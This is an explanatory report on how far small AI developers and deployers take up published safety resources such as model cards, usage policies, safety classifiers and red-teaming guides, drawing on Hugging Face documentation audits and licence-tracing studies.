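# Do small developers and deployers adopt published AI safety tools and guidance?

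## What the safety resources are, who is meant to use them, and how uptake is counted

Large AI laboratories, the websites that host models, and public bodies publish free material to help other people build AI systems safely. The main kinds are model cards, usage policies, safety classifiers and guides to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully so that its makers can find its faults before others do. Most of the people who could use this material are free to ignore it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the European and Californian laws on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models above very high thresholds of training compute. Developers below those thresholds work mostly under voluntary norms, guidance and tools.

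Many of the intended users of safety resources work outside the large laboratories. A small developer is a person, start-up, academic group or modest company that trains, adapts or republishes models without a frontier laboratory's staff or budget. A deployer puts a model, usually someone else's, into a product or service. Both are downstream of whoever supplied their model. Uptake means using a published resource in practice, not just knowing about it or approving of it. Uptake matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself when adoption varies among developers.

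### From the laboratory to the chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It includes a model card, a usage policy, a safety classifier and a testing guide. Such bundles are common. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) announced a toolkit for developers alongside the Gemma models, and Meta supplies similar material with its Llama models. A hobbyist downloads the model from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models). She fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data to change its behavior, using a few thousand customer-service conversations. The resulting model is chattier and more obliging than the original, and she republishes it under her own account. Five people who sell booking software to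 hair salons find it, like its tone, and use it for the chat feature on their site.

The laboratory's model card and policy can inform people from the day of release. Without the card, everyone downstream would have to guess which languages the laboratory had tested and which uses it had ruled out. The classifier and the testing guide have an effect only if somebody downstream uses them, which the laboratory cannot force anyone to do. It also cannot recall the model's weights once they are released.

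The hobbyist can use three of the four resources. She could keep the original card and add what she changed, keep the policy attached, and run the guide's tests on the model before and after her training. The tests are probably the most valuable, because fine-tuning can undo safeguards without her intending or noticing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to do this. The classifier matters less to her because she doesn't run a service. If she does none of this and her page reads "friendly support model, v2", the salon company won't get the link to the policy, the name of the classifier or any hint that the new model refuses less than the old one.

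The company could use all of these resources. It is one of the card's readers and one of the parties the policy addresses. It is also the only one of the three that handles customers' messages, so only it can put the classifier between those messages and the model. Only the company can test the finished chatbot with its own instructions and booking data. If it doesn't, nobody will have checked whether the chatbot reveals other clients' appointments before customers start using it. The laboratory can't help at this point because it doesn't know the chatbot exists.

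Real chains often run longer than this. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descendants of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 of them in a tree five generations deep. Eighteen came straight from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, which are copies that store the parameters at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. The other 128 all descended from just two of the fine-tunes. If the uploaders of those two left information off their pages, developers further down the tree had to do without it or get it from IBM.

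### The four resources

A **model card** is a document that accompanies a model and sets out its uses, limits, training and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the idea. It proposed a record of one or two pages in nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues cared most about test results broken down by group. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than other people. Filling in the headings costs little, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists a Hugging Face web application that helps with it. Testing is more expensive because it needs data labelled by group, and Mitchell and colleagues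 wanted the card updated with every release. They also conceded that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

A **usage policy**, or acceptable use policy, is a supplier's list of permitted and forbidden uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed writing such restrictions into the licences of AI systems to give them legal force. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions, with 69 in Anthropic's policy and 14 in that of Writer, a smaller start-up. A policy can bind users if the licence or terms of service include it, whereas a card's list of unsuitable uses is only advice. For the hobbyist, adoption means leaving the policy attached, which takes almost no effort. The company has to read it, write matching terms for its own customers and act when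 a customer breaks them.

A **safety classifier** is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or not, so that an application can block or flag them. The first tools available were services built for moderating online comments and posts, such as Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta released with open weights in December 2023. It judges users' messages and the model's replies as separate tasks, across six categories of harm. Meta built it on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, with seven billion parameters, largely to keep running costs down. Even so, an adopter has to host a second language model or pay someone to, accept a delay on each message it checks, and decide what the customer sees when it flags a message. Coverage is also a problem. Google's *ShieldGemma model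 card* describes a classifier for English text and four harms: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. It would be of little use to a salon with Portuguese-speaking customers, and it has no category for leaking a customer's appointment.

**Testing guides** range from chapters of advice to working software. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* takes a developer from choosing a use case through fine-tuning to evaluation, and includes good practice for red-teaming. Microsoft's toolkit, described in *PyRIT* (2024), automates attacks on a model. Microsoft's own red team had by then used it in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) expresses the hope that other organisations will use the toolkit to find weaknesses in their own systems, but describes it as a framework for red-teaming and security professionals. A five-person booking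 company has no such staff. To adopt the guide, it would have to take someone off other work, agree on what counts as a failure, and be willing to delay the launch if testing found problems. Red-teaming is therefore the most demanding of the four, at least for a company this size.

### Five stages of uptake

"Uses model cards" can mean anything from having heard of them to having prevented an injury by using one. Separating uptake into five stages is useful because each kind of evidence covers only some of them.

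| Stage | In the invented case | Evidence that can reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | The hobbyist knows that the testing guide exists | Surveys and interviews |
| Nominal presence | Her model's page has a card | Automated audits of hubs, licence tracing, searches of public code |
| Substantive use | The card tells readers what she changed and how the model then did in tests | Audits in which someone reads the text, release reports, interviews, outside tests of products |
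| Upkeep | She revises the card when she uploads a new version | Repeated snapshots of the same pages, version histories |
| Effect on harm | Fewer customers get a dangerous answer or someone else's data | Trials that measure outcomes, incident records |

Nominal presence is the easiest stage to measure, so the largest numbers in this field refer to it. A model card can qualify with almost no content, and the shortest one that Laufer and colleagues found was eleven characters long. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a card for 99.6% of them but safety-specific content for only 75.2%. Even the lower figure overstates safety testing, since their analysis looked for safety-related keywords, and a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" can contain those even if nobody tested the model.

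Whether a model counts as having a usage policy also depends on where researchers look for one. Chae and colleagues found usage policies for 21.2% of the same models. They left out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting that policy would have raised the result to about 40%. Their rule seems right for studying uptake, because a developer who reads only the model's page would never learn of the policy. But readers can't tell from the percentage alone which rule was used.

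Other kinds of evidence also have limits. The most-downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a safety classifier that detects explicit images. Its download count shows that many computers fetch it, but not whether any application blocks images as a result. Release reports give more detail, but they come from prominent developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) searched the reports and cards of the ten most-downloaded model families for mentions of safety techniques. This method cannot distinguish developers who did the work but didn't report it from those who did nothing. Evidence on harm is the scarcest. Researchers still lack a good way to tell whether anyone follows usage policies, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) points out.

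### Counting by model and counting by use

Suppose an audit covers N models. Let aᵢ be 1 if model i has the resource in question and 0 if it doesn't, and let dᵢ be the model's number of downloads. There are two natural ways to express uptake:

- Uptake by model = (1/N) Σ aᵢ
- Uptake by use = Σ dᵢaᵢ / Σ dᵢ

Uptake can be counted as the share of models that have a resource, such as a model card, or as the share of downloads that go to those models. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose one of ten models has a card and 900 downloads, while the other nine have no card and 100 downloads between them. Uptake is then 10% by model (1/10) and 90% by downloads (900/1,000). Someone could accurately quote the first figure to argue that documentation is failing, or the second to argue that it is fine.

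The example is not extreme. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, found that over 70% of the models on Hugging Face had no downloads and that 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. A count by model therefore mostly covers models nobody uses, including abandoned experiments and homework, while a count by use mostly covers a few famous models. The share of use covered by model cards could stay close to 100% even if every small developer on the site stopped writing them tomorrow. A more sensible way to measure what small developers do is to count by model but exclude models with few downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of downloads.

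The download figures are unreliable. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files in a model's folder, and the company's documentation on exporting these figures says they are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Machines make many of the requests. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests fetch OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. If 850 of the 900 downloads in the earlier example came from a test server like that, uptake by use would fall from 90% to 33%.

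When a salon company downloads a hobbyist's version of a laboratory's model, an analyst can credit the download to the hobbyist or to the laboratory. Longpre and colleagues use both methods for different purposes. Crediting the laboratory is misleading for measuring documentation, because it would record a download of a well-documented model by people who never saw the documentation.

### Why "small" is hard to observe

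None of these counts identifies small developers. Hubs record account names, but not how many people are behind an account or what they earn. Longpre and colleagues had to scrape each organisation's type from Hugging Face's web pages, and those types are broad. "Company" includes both Google and a two-founder start-up, while "user" includes hobbyists as well as engineers at large firms who upload things at the weekend. It is still worth asking whether small developers adopt safety resources, because individual users' models rose from 16.5% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 38.7% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0%.

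Researchers therefore use proxies for developer size, most often download rank. Download rank is a poor proxy because a large laboratory's forgotten side project ranks low, while individuals can rank very high. In Longpre and colleagues' all-time table, one person's account, Bingsu, has 5.3% of downloads, more than Facebook or OpenAI. A study of the top 500 models covers only popular models, so it can't show whether small developers adopt safety tools and guidance.

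Surveying people directly avoids the stand-in but gets answers from few of them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) started from 90,351 accounts that had published language models on Hugging Face, found public email addresses for 5,981, wrote to about 700 and got 50 answers. Deployers are even harder to find. The same study searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 169,314 applications that load models from Hugging Face. Such a search covers only public code, so it would miss the salon company, which keeps its code private.

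## Audits of model cards on Hugging Face

Model cards are the easiest of the four resources to study from outside because on Hugging Face they are public text files that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a card as a README.md file in the model's folder, written in Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) with some metadata added. Since 2022, several groups have counted how many models come with information on risks or safety. Their figures range from 2.2% to 75.2%, mostly because they differed in which models they counted and what they accepted as information.

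### How an audit works

To audit model cards, a researcher collects them, applies a rule to decide which topics each card covers, and calculates the share of cards or models that cover each topic. Each of these steps can make the results misleading.

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) describe downloading every model card on Hugging Face in December 2025, which took almost 18 days. They counted 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881 had no card, so about 67% had one. Fourteen of the card files contained model parameters instead of documentation, 56.52 gigabytes in all. Fourteen errors have no real effect on a count of 1.6 million cards, but a few very large files can distort the average length. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the longest card has about 2.8 million words, which helps raise the average to 436 words, compared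 with a median of 238.

It is hard to determine what a card covers because uploaders can name their sections anything. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about using the model. If an uploader describes a model's weaknesses under the heading "Where it gets confused", a program that looks for the word "limitations" will record that the card lists none.

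The opposite error, crediting a developer with a risk section she never wrote, is probably more common. Some software libraries automatically create a card with headings and stock text when a developer uploads a model. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, lists examples of this text. One is "More information needed", and another is an instruction to users to be aware of the model's "risks, biases and limitations". Because an audit of risk documentation would search for those same words, a careless one will count an unedited template as a risk section.

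The placeholder text is common. When Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in all the cards they had downloaded, the two most frequent were "information" and "needed", almost certainly because of the placeholder.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 words that occur in a draft documentation standard but, by their count, in none of the 1.58 million cards. The list includes "available", "number" and "benchmarks". It isn't credible that a mostly English collection of that size never uses the word "available", so some step in the text processing must have removed these words. Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat the absences as a finding about developers that needs further investigation, rather than as a processing error.

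The percentages can also mislead, because some audits divide by the number of cards and others by the number of models. If 40% of models have a card and 20% of cards discuss limitations, then 8% of models have a card that discusses limitations. People often quote such figures without saying whether they are shares of cards or of models.

### What the cards contained in 2022 and 2024

*What's documented in AI?* reports an early large-scale audit. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face held 74,970 models from 20,455 accounts, and 32,111 of the models (42.8%, although the paper gives 44.2%) had a card. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so a person choosing a popular model would usually have found a card.

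The researchers detected sections by searching for associated words, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Part of the difference may be that software can generate text about training, as it did about environmental impact. Of the 639 cards with an environmental-impact section, 542 had text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build models automatically. A limitations section is harder to automate because it depends on what people will do with the model.

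Many of the sections that did exist contained little information. In the researchers' topic analysis, 26.9% of evaluation sections reported results, or about 4% of all cards. Data problems appeared in 30.1% of limitations sections and problems with the model itself in 27.2%. Among the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the supplier, but the salon company can't use it to work out what to test for.

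Chakraborti and colleagues repeated the audit in June 2024 with stricter rules. They started from 700,072 models and kept the 456,545 that looked ready to run, based on signs such as a tag for the model's task or a button that generates code for loading it. They then used Hugging Face's card scanner to find completed sections and excluded stock phrases. Some form of evaluation appeared in the cards of 15.9% of the models, and risks or limitations appeared in the cards of 2.2%. About one model in a thousand had a card with both of these and a carbon footprint.

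The fall from 17.4% to 2.2% partly reflects a change in denominator, since the 2022 figure is a share of cards and the 2024 figure is a share of models. As a share of models, the 2022 figure is about 7.5%. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute their lower result to removing the placeholders, and report that it stays much lower when they divide by cards, as the earlier audit did. The site had also grown enormously, so the two audits cover different groups of people. Even 2.2% is a generous estimate of how many models have substantive risk descriptions, because the researchers did not judge whether the risks described were the right ones.

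### More cards, with less in them

The share of models with a card rose from 39.62% in an earlier count by Bangash, Stinson, Adams and their co-authors (2023) to 67.04% by 2025, when Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models. It was almost the same in the December 2025 count. In three years, the share rose by more than half while the number of models grew about thirtyfold. Model cards are therefore a success if the measure is only whether a card exists.

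Laufer and colleagues used the tags that link fine-tuned models to their parents to study how documentation changes from one generation to the next. Model cards become shorter over successive generations, and more of them consist of templates and automatically generated text. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's, which indicates that developers tend to make changes in the same direction rather than at random.

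A short model card can still be useful. If the hobbyist wrote three sentences naming the parent model, describing the data she added and reporting how the new model did on the original tests, they would serve the salon company better than ten pages copied from the laboratory. The tag naming the parent model also lets readers find the fuller card. But the laboratory's test results may no longer hold after fine-tuning, and automatically generated text is unlikely to include new ones. A card's length and its resemblance to a template don't show whether the uploader ran any tests, so Laufer and colleagues' findings are only suggestive on this point.

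Much of the rise in the share of models with cards probably comes from the same templates. A library that creates a card for every upload will raise that share even if the developer never opens the file.

### Sorting cards into fields by machine

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of what a model is made from and what is documented about it. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) took a list of 2,942,466 models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran them through a program that reads a model's page and sorts what it finds into fixed fields. The program comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security.

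The program filled in the licence field for 73.14% of the models, the training-dataset field for 39.35%, the technical-limitations field for 16.74%, and the safety-risk-assessment field for 9.76%. Almost every model had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had more than placeholder text there.

The figures for licences and datasets are the most trustworthy of these, because uploaders can enter both in the card's metadata, which a program can read without interpreting prose. Three-fifths of models with some real use do not declare a training dataset in a form that a program can find.

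The program's results for fields that depend on prose look unreliable. It recorded no intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics or training information for any of the 97,940 models. Yet training was the topic that the 2022 audit found most often, and Chakraborti and colleagues found evaluation for nearly one model in six. Intended use was a recurring topic in Mamirov and colleagues' 100 cards, and Hugging Face asks every uploader to describe it, so the count of zero is almost certainly the program's error. The 0.22% for model descriptions appears to have the same problem, since even a minimal card usually includes one.

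Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 of the generated files by hand against the program's own score reports, which confirms only that they copied the scores correctly. To find what the program missed, they would have had to compare the files with the model cards. OWASP itself cautions on the program's web page that much of the information about models is unstructured, and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks and better automated extraction as work in progress.

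The overall score that the program gives each model is even less use. It adds up five categories:

Score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields present in category i / fields in category i)

Here Wᵢ is the number of points a category is worth and P is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete. The category averages imply that a typical model earned about 57 points before the penalty. Twenty of these were for required fields that every generated file contains, such as a serial number and a format version, and fewer than six were for documentation in the model card. A model with almost no documentation could therefore score close to the average.

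The program's output still separates better-documented models from worse-documented ones. Among models with a licence, a declared dataset and a linked research paper, the program found limitations for 37.02% and a safety-risk assessment for 28.57%. Among models with none of the three, the figures were 2.87% and 1.33%. Purely random output would not produce such a gap, so the ranking is believable even though the percentages are probably too low.

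### Popularity and depth

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models and found that the more popular ones did not have more safety language in their cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related words (R² below 0.01) across several ways of fitting a line to the data. The developer's identity mattered far more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few, while cards for widely used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI varied across the whole range. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand does not drive documentation.

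That conclusion goes further than the data, because every model in the sample is among the 500 most popular of more than two million. Such a narrow range can hide an effect of popularity that does appear across all models. In the 2022 audit, 39.0% of the 100 most-downloaded cards had a limitations section, against 17.4% of all cards, and 47.0% had an evaluation section, against 15.4%. The contrast is sharper for datasets, which also have cards on Hugging Face. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* examined 7,433 dataset cards and found every suggested section filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most-downloaded, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

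Bajcsy and Keyrouz observed both patterns in one study, though with small samples. They ranked model cards by how much vocabulary each shared with the draft standard, then compared this ranking with the ranking by downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was −0.04 among 39 of the most popular models and 0.33 among 100 models drawn from across the range below 100,000 downloads.

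So more popular models tend to have better cards, but only up to a certain level of popularity. Above that level, the quality of a card depends on who made the model. None of this shows why popularity and documentation are linked. Good documentation may attract users, or an organisation with the staff to write a good card may also have the staff to build a good model.

### Why one audit gives 75.2% and another 9.76%

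| Audit | Models covered | What counts as coverage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What's documented in AI?* | All 74,970 models, October 2022 | Words linked to a limitations section | 17.4% of cards |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready-to-run models, June 2024 | A completed risk section, stock phrases removed | 2.2% of models |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied types, 2025 | Safety evaluation at least mentioned | About 65% of cards |
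| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded, January 2026 | Words from a safety list, anywhere in the card | 75.2% of models |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | A safety-risk field that the program could fill | 9.76% of models |

The figures in the last two rows were published in the same year, and both concern Hugging Face. They are compatible, but each on its own would leave a reader with a firm and quite different view of whether developers document safety.

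Part of the gap between the two audits comes from the choice of models. The 500 models in Chae and colleagues' sample could make up at most about 0.5% of Erfan and colleagues' sample. The 2022 audit gives a rough idea of the effect, since its rate for limitations sections fell by a little over half from the top 100 cards to all cards. If the rate for safety words fell in the same proportion, 75.2% would become about 34%. The true fall is probably smaller, because the 2022 figure for all cards includes many for models that hardly anyone downloaded. Popularity could therefore account for up to about 41 of the 65 percentage points in the gap.

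The word list explains much of the rest. Chae and colleagues built it from the risk categories in a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and some entries are very loose. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so a card that mentions "multilingual capabilities" is counted as mentioning weapons. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, although in a model card it often means the software needed to run the model. "Synthetic", a common description of training data, counts towards obscene and abusive content.

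This would explain why weapons were the second most common category, found in 256 of the 500 cards, when half of all popular model cards are unlikely to discuss them. The words for harmful bias are more specific, and they appeared in 183 cards, or 36.6%. That is close to the 39.0% of top cards that had a limitations section in 2022, and it is probably a better guide to how many popular cards mention a social risk. Reducing it in the same proportion as before gives about 16% for the wider population. This figure is too rough to quote as an estimate, but it shows that the choice of models and the choice of words are enough to account for most of the difference between the two audits.

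The remaining difference comes from what each method counts and from the program's errors. A keyword search counts a bare warning, but the program fills a safety-risk field only when it recognises a passage as an assessment of risk. The program missed every statement of intended use, so it will have missed some risk assessments too.

Mamirov and colleagues' 65% is weak support for the higher figure. Over 90% of their 100 cards included evaluation metrics, a far larger share than in any of the large audits, so their selection clearly favoured well-documented models. They also graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and safety evaluation was often only mentioned.

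Probably between a tenth and a third of models with some real use therefore have cards that contain anything specific about risks or limits. The share whose cards report a safety test must be lower, but none of these audits measured it.

### What the audits show about small developers

Chae and colleagues' top 500 includes so many Qwen models that it reveals little about small developers. It does show that large companies don't always document their models well, since Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is enormous and its cards give little detail. When Chae and colleagues grouped the cards by similarity of text, the large vendors formed clusters of their own, while the remaining developers were widely scattered, so an average for those developers would describe few of them.

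Chakraborti and colleagues' data are much better for this purpose, because individuals contributed 87.57% of the 456,545 models. Even if individuals had written every risk section, only about 2.5% of their models would have one. This upper limit holds however individuals compare with companies, but it could be too low if the scanner missed risks described under unusual headings.

They also tested which features of a project are associated with risk documentation. This analysis covered the 7,092 models whose size and training data were known. Risk sections were more common in this group, at 7.86%, presumably because developers who publish their data are unusually open. They then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Larger teams were more likely to document risks, with an increase of one standard deviation in team size (on a logarithmic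 scale) raising the odds by about 21%. Whether the developer was a company made no significant difference. Developers who had published many models were less likely to document risks than those who had published few.

In a smaller set of 789 language models that had competed on a public leaderboard, the effect of team size was larger, and companies were less likely than others to document risks. Higher-scoring models were also less likely to have a risk section, with the odds falling 53.4% for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. These are associations in unusual samples, and the statistical model for the larger sample of 7,092 explains only a small part of the variation. Still, they suggest that team size matters more than whether the developer is a business, so a two-founder start-up should be closer to a hobbyist than to Google in how often it documents risks.

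Mamirov and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by size. In a separate exercise, they scored 50 models from large and small providers, using three language models to grade the documentation that a web search found. The leading laboratories scored around 80% and smaller providers between 40% and 65%. The scoring scheme accounts for some of this gap. A fifth of the marks are for critical risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a quarter are for safety evaluations that include deception and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). These criteria are reasonable for a frontier laboratory, but a small company that publishes a program for sorting photographs of crops would lose marks for leaving them out, even though the omission would not make anyone less safe.

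### Uploads that nobody uses

The third of models without a card and the 2.2% with a risk section are poor measures of danger to the public, because most uploads go unused. A student who uploads her homework without a risk assessment has done nothing wrong. In Bajcsy and Keyrouz's ranking of 2.3 million models, the model in roughly 100,000th place had only about 100 downloads. Chakraborti and colleagues found that applications hosted on Hugging Face used only 5.46% of their ready-to-run models.

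But the gaps remain when homework projects are excluded. Erfan and colleagues excluded every model with 100 downloads or fewer, and most of the remaining models still declared no dataset. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes an attempt to gather good examples of model cards from the 10,000 most-downloaded models of October 2023. These models were among the least likely on the site to be abandoned experiments, yet the researchers found that most of their cards were incomplete and some were little more than copies of other cards. They therefore had to select the best cards to use as a standard.

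The measures of use are also incomplete, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. The 5.46% covers only applications on Hugging Face itself, so it would not include the salon company's chatbot. An obscure model can matter because other models are built from it. Most of IBM's Granite family descends from two fine-tunes that may have looked like experiments when their uploaders published them.

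The models most worth auditing are those with more than a hundred downloads but outside the top 500, where a small developer is most likely to have users and least likely to have a documentation team. The only audit that concentrates on this group relied on a program that could not detect statements of intended use. A few people could do better by reading 400 cards drawn at random from the group, enough to estimate the share that report a safety test to within about five percentage points.

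## Usage policies and licence terms as models are passed on

Unlike a model card, a usage policy can bind a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and a company that uses the fine-tuned version. Whether it does depends on how the policy reaches them. Some suppliers write the policy into a custom licence, while others publish it on a separate page and release the model under a standard open-source licence.

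### Two routes to a downstream developer

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates the company's acceptable use policy by reference, so the policy is part of the agreement even though its text is on another page. Anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the model, accepts all the agreement's terms. Meta can end the agreement over any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which cover the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, among others, also contain use restrictions.

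Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older Gemma models, are stricter about passing models on. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the restrictions in their own agreements "as an enforceable provision". Google counts a hosted service as distribution, so if the salon company's chatbot ran on one of these models, the company would have to bind its own customers to the restrictions too.

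Alibaba, by contrast, releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and puts its rules on a separate page. Its *Usage Policy* covers the company's "open-source models" and treats using them as consent to the policy. A well-meaning business might not guess some of the rules, such as the requirement that a qualified professional review the model's output before anyone relies on it for a medical, legal or financial decision.

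### Why a separate policy may not bind anyone

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) gives every recipient a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, adapt and distribute the work. People who redistribute it must include the licence, mark the files they changed, keep existing notices and pass on the contents of any NOTICE file. None of these conditions restricts how anyone uses the work. Chae and colleagues argue that such a broad grant leaves no legal room for use restrictions, and that it often overrides a usage policy published with the licence.

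Alibaba could still make a separate contract with its users, but they would have to agree to it. US courts have been sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, where a website links to its terms and treats every visitor as having accepted them. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which a federal appeals court held that a link on each page of a shop's website did not give customers enough notice of the terms. A developer who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face is not shown such a link.

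Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Alibaba's *Model Governance* lists automated checks, human review, user reports and limits on accounts. These measures can work against customers who use Qwen on Alibaba's servers, but Alibaba has no account to suspend when a hobbyist runs downloaded weights on her own computer.

Custom licences have a stronger legal basis, though perhaps not by much. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that the legal basis for such terms is weak, because model creators probably don't own a copyright in their weights and in many cases have no valid contract with the people they would want to sue. Copyright matters because it binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Courts have not settled whether weights can be copyrighted. If they can't, Meta may be able to hold the hobbyist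 to the licence she accepted, but probably not somebody who got the model from her and never saw that licence.

### What the most popular models carry

In Chae and colleagues' sample of the 500 most-downloaded models, 85.0% state a licence, while 21.2% refer to a usage policy. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, cover 61.4% of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0.

Google's terms incorporate Gemma's usage policy by reference, as Meta's licence does for Llama, although Chae and colleagues classify it as a separate document, like Qwen's. With that classification corrected, all 106 models that refer to a policy have it incorporated into their licence. The sample also contains 96 Qwen models, so the two approaches were about equally common among the most popular models, but only incorporation into the licence presented the policy to developers.

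Those counts date from January 2026, and suppliers have since moved away from custom licences. In April, Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the newest Gemma models would come under Apache 2.0, so that developers would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta made the same choice in August for a new open-weight model (*Muse Glimmer Model Card*, 2026). The EU's AI Act may encourage this shift. It exempts most models under free and open-source licences from the duty to supply documentation to downstream developers, and a licence with use restrictions probably doesn't qualify. The share of new models with a usage policy in the licence will therefore probably fall, whatever small developers do.

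### From a model to its fine-tunes

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, each made up of a parent model and one fine-tuned from it. The licence changed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000 times. To see whether these changes tended to go in one direction, the researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher licence to a lower one. Gemma's licence came first, followed by those for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences much further down. About 84% of the changes went down this ranking. If the changes had been random, no ranking would have fitted much more than half of them.

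Fine-tunes therefore tend to have looser licences than their parents. The Gemma licence was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive licences, although Google requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the Gemma terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of the licences that uploaders report, so many parent models had no use restrictions for fine-tuners to drop. The 14.98% figure therefore doesn't mean that 85% of fine-tuners respect restrictive terms. The rate among Gemma and Llama fine-tunes alone could be much higher, but Laufer and colleagues don't give it.

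The data also contain only one licence per model, so a count of licence tags could make it appear that a developer had dropped the parent model's terms when it had kept them. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a group of small models that were subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of the models it built them from.

### From a model to an application

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of models with those of the software that uses them. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for Python code that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. A program checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. The researchers extracted each project's licences from its files.

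The study found a licence conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%). In most of these, the model had a restrictive licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications using models with licences written for machine learning, such as Llama's and the RAIL family, kept a licence of that kind. For non-commercial licences, the figure was 6.7%.

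The 35.5% depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues read machine-learning licences, which they take to require every application to include the original terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence. When they tested the same links against the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which doesn't cover use-based restrictions, the conflict rate was 3.2%. A table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. At least 110,701 of the conflicts start from a machine-learning licence, and without them the 35.5% would fall to about 4.9%. Nearly all applications that use models like Llama count as conflicts, so the 35.5% mostly measures how many applications use such models.

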